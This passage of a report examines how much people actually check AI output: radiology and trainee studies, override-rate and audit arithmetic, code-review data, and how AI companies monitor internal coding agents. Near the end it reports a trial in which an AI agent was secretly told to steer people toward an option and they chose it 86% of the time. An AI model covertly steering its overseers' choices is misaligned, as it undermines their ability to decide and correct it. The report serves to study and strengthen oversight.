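| Aneurysms found | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| False marks rated "certainly not" an aneurysm | 19 → 7 of 30 | 18 → 14 of 30 | 19 → 19 of 30 |
| MRI follow-up recommended for false marks | 9 → 21 of 30 | 7 → 9 of 30 | 8 → 6 of 30 |

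The least and most experienced radiologists saved similar shares of their time, 28% and 23%. But when the AI marked something harmless, the least experienced doubted their own judgement and recommended many more unnecessary scans. The most experienced dismissed harmless findings as often as they had without AI, so they seem to have saved effort. The least experienced let the AI make part of the decision, although its marks also led them to every aneurysm.

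The study included only three radiologists at each level, and the changes in how many healthy patients they cleared could easily be due to chance. The study also did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed the software would rarely miss one, which could lead them to look less carefully at unmarked vessels.

Some radiologists said that in practice they might recommend a follow-up to avoid legal trouble, even if they did not believe the AI's mark. A radiologist who does this has judged the image independently but still lets the AI determine what happens to the patient. A test that records only diagnoses would not detect this effect.

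*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study that randomly varied the AI's advice. Twenty trainee radiologists read 15 written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, half the trainees saw a sensible estimate and half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The trainees then chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

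Trainees in their first three years made the correct recommendation 77.3% of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3% of the time with wrong ones. For cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. More advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were hardly affected (90.7% and 89.3%). They also had little confidence in the wrong estimates, while the junior trainees had moderate confidence in them.

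Since trainees saw the right or wrong version at random, the 32-point gap means the AI's estimate determined at least about a third of the junior trainees' recommendations. Neither this study nor the mammogram experiment had an arm without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because good estimates helped and how much because bad ones harmed. The study did not measure reading time. Its cases were short texts with no real patients or images, and two radiologists decided the correct answers by consensus.

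Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that the AI had larger effects on recommendations than on BI-RADS categories. They suggest that a trainee can describe a lesion correctly and still follow the AI's recommendation. Checking only the category would then miss some of the AI's influence.

### Why the results differ

Where assistance saved time, the savings were surprisingly similar across studies, usually between a fifth and just over a quarter. The decision results varied more, with law students catching most of the tool's errors at one extreme and junior trainees often following badly wrong estimates at the other. Several differences between the studies probably contribute to this variation.

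The first is how much work checking takes. The law students saved 30% to 34% of their time on requirements that involve searching many pages, but only 18% on the chain of ownership of a debt, which requires more reasoning once the documents are found. In the DeepMind study, people had to decide whether sources were trustworthy and whether they settled the claim. The assistant gave them more to weigh, and the work took longer.

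Checking also takes knowledge. The junior trainees had all the information about an invented breast case on the page but still followed wrong estimates, presumably because they weren't sure what the findings meant. This may be why better access to evidence isn't enough for beginners, and why the same false mark on a brain scan misled them but not their seniors.

Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories may leave more room for doubt than deciding whether a particular vessel bulges. Experts can also rely on an AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently kept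 effective authority, but they gained little from the AI's better answers.

The kind of error the AI makes also matters. A false mark draws the radiologist's eye to the place where she can see that the AI is wrong, but a missed aneurysm leaves no mark, so she has to search the whole scan to find it. Likewise, when the court tool misses a defect, the reviewer has to search the whole file. Studies that test only false alarms may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch the AI's errors.

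The error rate also varied. The court tool was wrong on about 7% of recommendations, the DeepMind assistant on about 40% of the selected sentences, and the estimates in the breast-imaging study on half of the cases. As with seeded errors, reviewers may miss a larger share of errors in ordinary use, where errors are rarer, but there are also fewer to miss. A tool can therefore mislead reviewers when it is wrong and still improve the overall result, which may partly explain the results of large screening studies such as MASAI and PRAIM.

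Some tools could raise more false alarms in ordinary use than in the experiment. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only one in nine of the patients flagged by a typical detection system would have one. Radiologists might learn to distrust these flags, or they might keep ordering follow-up scans to be safe.

Finally, the studies differ in whether the AI's output led people to the evidence. The trainees in the breast-imaging study saw a percentage and a short interpretation, which they could accept or reject but not trace to a source. The court tool linked each recommendation to the file, which usually contained the answer. But links don't seem to be enough, because the fact-checkers who did worst when the AI was wrong saw the same quotations as those who did best, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict.

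## How can an organisation detect the shift in daily use?

Most experiments are short, but a reviewer may use the same tool for years and gradually check less. Her office could easily miss the change, because it usually has no group working without the AI to compare her with and no list of right answers. But it does have logs from its case software, which can record how long each decision took, how often the reviewer overrode the AI, which pages she opened, and which cases skipped review.

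None of these logs is enough by itself. Decision times and opened pages can look the same whether or not reviewers are checking properly. The share of cases that people see is the most reliable of the four, since nobody can check a case without opening it, but it doesn't show how well reviewers checked the cases they opened.

### What an override rate can show

A low override rate is right for an accurate AI and alarming for a poor one. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer who overrides it in 1% must be rejecting a right recommendation at least half the time. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the same reviewer is catching at most a fifth of its errors. In general,

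catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ AI's error rate

An office that has measured the AI's error rate can put an upper limit on the catch rate without examining any overrides. The log gives no lower limit, because every override could be a mistake.

The log should also count only overrides that took effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that can stop an action from an advisory review, in which a rejection is recorded but the action can still go ahead.

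### An example with 10,000 cases a month

Suppose an office decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases a month with an AI tool, and audits show that the AI is wrong in 5% of them, or 500 a month. These invented figures compare the first month with a month one year later:

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Overrides | 300 | 100 |
| AI errors corrected | 250 | 80 |
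| Right recommendations rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% | 80 ÷ 500 = 16% |
| Wrong final decisions | 250 + 50 = 300 | 420 + 20 = 440 |

Reviewers used to catch half of the AI's errors and now catch about one in six. But the office's logs would show that time per case had halved and that agreement with the AI had risen from 97% to 99%, and a manager could reasonably take both as signs that the tool had improved.

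The reviewers are still useful, because accepting every recommendation would produce 500 wrong decisions. The faster reviews also save 500 hours a month, or about three and a half hours for each of the 140 extra wrong decisions. The office needs to know about those extra mistakes to decide whether the time saved justifies them. It might accept them if a mistake is quick to undo, and refuse if a mistake means that somebody loses a home.

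An organisation that checked only the overrides would miss the change, because the share that were right barely fell, from 83% in the first month to 80% a year later. The errors reviewers missed are all in cases where they agreed with the AI.

The office also has to keep measuring the AI's error rate. If the AI had improved and now made only 160 errors a month, the override log would be identical, but its 80 corrections would be half of the errors and the catch rate would not have changed.

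### A monitoring routine

The routine starts before launch, when the office times a sample of unaided cases and audits the decisions while the tool runs in the background without showing reviewers its output. This gives the unaided time, the unaided accuracy and the AI-alone baseline. It delays the launch and requires a few hundred audited cases, but METR's experience with developers who no longer wanted to work without AI suggests that the office may be unable to collect the unaided measurements later.

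After launch, an auditor regularly decides a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The sample has to include both agreements and overrides. In the later month of the example, the auditor could take all 100 overrides and a random 500 of the 9,900 agreements. She would expect to find about 21 errors among the sampled agreements. Each represents 19.8 errors in the full set, so reviewers missed an estimated 416. The estimated catch rate is 80 ÷ (80 + 416), or 16%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 23%. The same method in the first month would give 50%, with an interval of about 37% to 63%, so the office could be confident that the rate had fallen.

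A plain random sample would be much less informative. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items have a defect, so a random sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking extra items from the rare groups avoids this, provided the auditor weights the results to match the real mix of cases, as in the calculation above.

Audits take more time than any other part of the routine. If one auditor spends ten minutes per case, 600 cases take 100 hours, a fifth of the time that the faster reviews save. The court study used three research assistants, who each spent 14 minutes per case. At that rate the audit would take 420 hours, most of the time saved. An office that needs that level of care could audit once a quarter.

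Reviewers should also decide some cases without the tool. If a case takes ten minutes unaided and three with the AI, deciding 100 a month unaided adds about 12 hours of work. These cases help explain a fall in the catch rate. If reviewers are still as accurate unaided as they were before launch but catch few of the AI's errors, they are probably relying on it too much. If their unaided accuracy has fallen too, they may be out of practice, and telling them to check more carefully won't help much. The AI will get only about five of the 100 cases wrong, so the office would have to combine many months of results or use closed cases on which audits found the AI wrong.

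Seeded errors would detect the change in the example fastest. With 50 a month, reviewers would go from catching about 25 to about eight. Reviewing them takes little time, but somebody has to prepare realistic errors and remove them before they affect anyone. American clinical laboratories already work under a similar rule. As Pistillo and colleagues note, the laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients.

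The office should then split the results by workload, case type and reviewer. Suppose the AI's 500 errors in the later month were split evenly between quiet and busy days, and reviewers caught 64 (26%) of those on quiet days and 16 (6%) of those on busy days. The obvious remedy would be fewer cases per day. Splitting the results takes almost no extra work, but the groups quickly become too small to be reliable. With 20 reviewers, the monthly audit would find about one missed error per reviewer, so individual scores would mostly reflect chance.

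Some work doesn't come in separate cases. A research project may take weeks and involve hundreds of AI agents, with one person accepting the result at the end. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits for AI developers in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they would have to understand the design and implementation thoroughly, but they wouldn't have to explain model behaviour that nobody in the field understands. If they failed, development of that work would stop until they could explain it, and repeated failures would have wider consequences.

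This proposal would measure whether people could have caught an error, not whether they did. Still, agreeing on the consequences in advance is a good idea for any of these checks. Without an agreed threshold, an office that finds a catch rate of 16% will be tempted to decide that 16% is enough.

### How targets distort the measures

Staff who know that their manager tracks a number can change it without changing what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the office in the example requires reviewers to override the AI in at least 3% of cases. They could meet the target by rejecting another 200 correct recommendations. Overrides would return to 300 and the catch rate would stay at 16%, but wrong decisions would rise from 440 to 640, more than if the office had no reviewers.

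A ceiling on overrides forces reviewers near the limit to accept recommendations they believe are wrong. Speed targets have a similar effect when agreeing is quicker than overriding. If an office rewards reviewers for anything, the safest choice is audited accuracy, measured over a period long enough for chance to even out.

A target can draw attention away from what matters even when the number it tracks is accurate. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

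The company reached its goal. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had padded the count, such as by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found little. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose mainly after each developer started using AI and changed little when the target was announced. But the target counted only merged work, so it didn't measure what happened to review.

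### Evidence from code review

The total number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers took on much of the difference:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
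| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they did not do less reviewing overall. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and the merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He et al. call essentially flat. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but neither measure would reliably detect a gradual decline, because the merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are and people revert only the mistakes they notice. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or defects may be building up unseen. Finding out would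 require a blind audit of the merged code.

Human reviewers don't seem to have treated the AI's work more leniently. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The label wasn't assigned at random, so the AI-written changes may have differed in other ways. The fall in human review seems to have affected all pull requests as the volume grew.

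Reviewers themselves say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI:

| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
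| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

If reviewers did all this, AI-written code would increase verification effort per change. But these are self-reports, and a reviewer who insists on reasoning through every critical case may not manage it when her workload doubles. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, also suggests caution. The researchers told 385 developers that a proposed change came from a person or from an AI, and found no clear effect on whether they accepted it. Greater complexity did lead the developers to accept more wrong changes.

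The survey also found that reviewers have trouble knowing whom to ask. 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause their review of AI-written changes, compared with 14.6% for changes written by people. A reviewer can ask a colleague why he chose a method, but the person who submits an AI's code may not know why the AI chose it.

Records from open-source projects are harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these contributors, those who didn't own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, whereas the reverse was true for work done without AI. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes written by AI agents merged faster on average than those written by people, but changes from four of the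 five agents drew more comments. Faster merging could be a sign of less checking, but the extra comments suggest otherwise, and the agents may simply have had smaller, better-defined tasks.

### People and agents at AI companies

AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale because their own agents now do much of the work of developing new models. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore. In a November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and their monitors, collected what companies have disclosed and proposed what else they should measure.

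According to one calculation from OpenAI's disclosures, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions went to a person for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is roughly one in every one to two million transcripts overall. The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

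These figures cover only dedicated safety review. They exclude engineers who read the code their own agents wrote, so people presumably look at a larger share of agents' work. A tiny share is as ambiguous as a low override rate. It could be enough if the monitors rarely miss anything serious and pass on the right 50 transcripts, but dangerous if they don't. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch the problems that reach them.

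Automation levels describe how work is divided between people and AI. The research group Epoch AI has proposed a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues and Pistillo and colleagues both report Anthropic's figures for its own AI research and development. In August 2026, more than 90% of this work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, up from less than 1% at AL4 in February. Anthropic says in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings.

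A level doesn't show whether the person who approves the work has understood it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that in a typical session people make most decisions about what to do and the AI makes most decisions about how. This finding doesn't show understanding either, because someone who approves the AI's plan without thinking may still appear to have decided what to do. Averages can also hide a line of research in which the AI leads every task, so Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report levels for each type of task and flag any such line.

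They also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the remedy, in three parts: until a monitor flags the action, until a person starts reviewing the flag, and until somebody fixes the problem. OpenAI has disclosed these times for one incident. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Measuring only how quickly people open flags would have left out the longest delay. A sudden surge in flags can also lengthen the total time. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years, although a company would probably speed up in an emergency.

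Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring checking by planting flaws throughout the agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. A company should also report the two stages separately. If monitors flag 90% of the flaws and people recognise 30% of those they are shown, the combined catch rate is 27%, and even monitors that flagged every flaw would raise it only to 30%.

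Some decisions matter too much to delegate, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, test those people with deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, and measure the share of flawed proposals they override. No company has published such a figure. The closest evidence in the report comes from an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Like an agreement fraction, the 86% includes people who would have chosen it anyway.

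As with any count of overrides, the company would also have to report how many sound proposals people rejected. These decisions are also rare. A company that makes ten a year would have to add many fictitious proposals to get a reliable figure, and the people deciding would soon learn to expect them.
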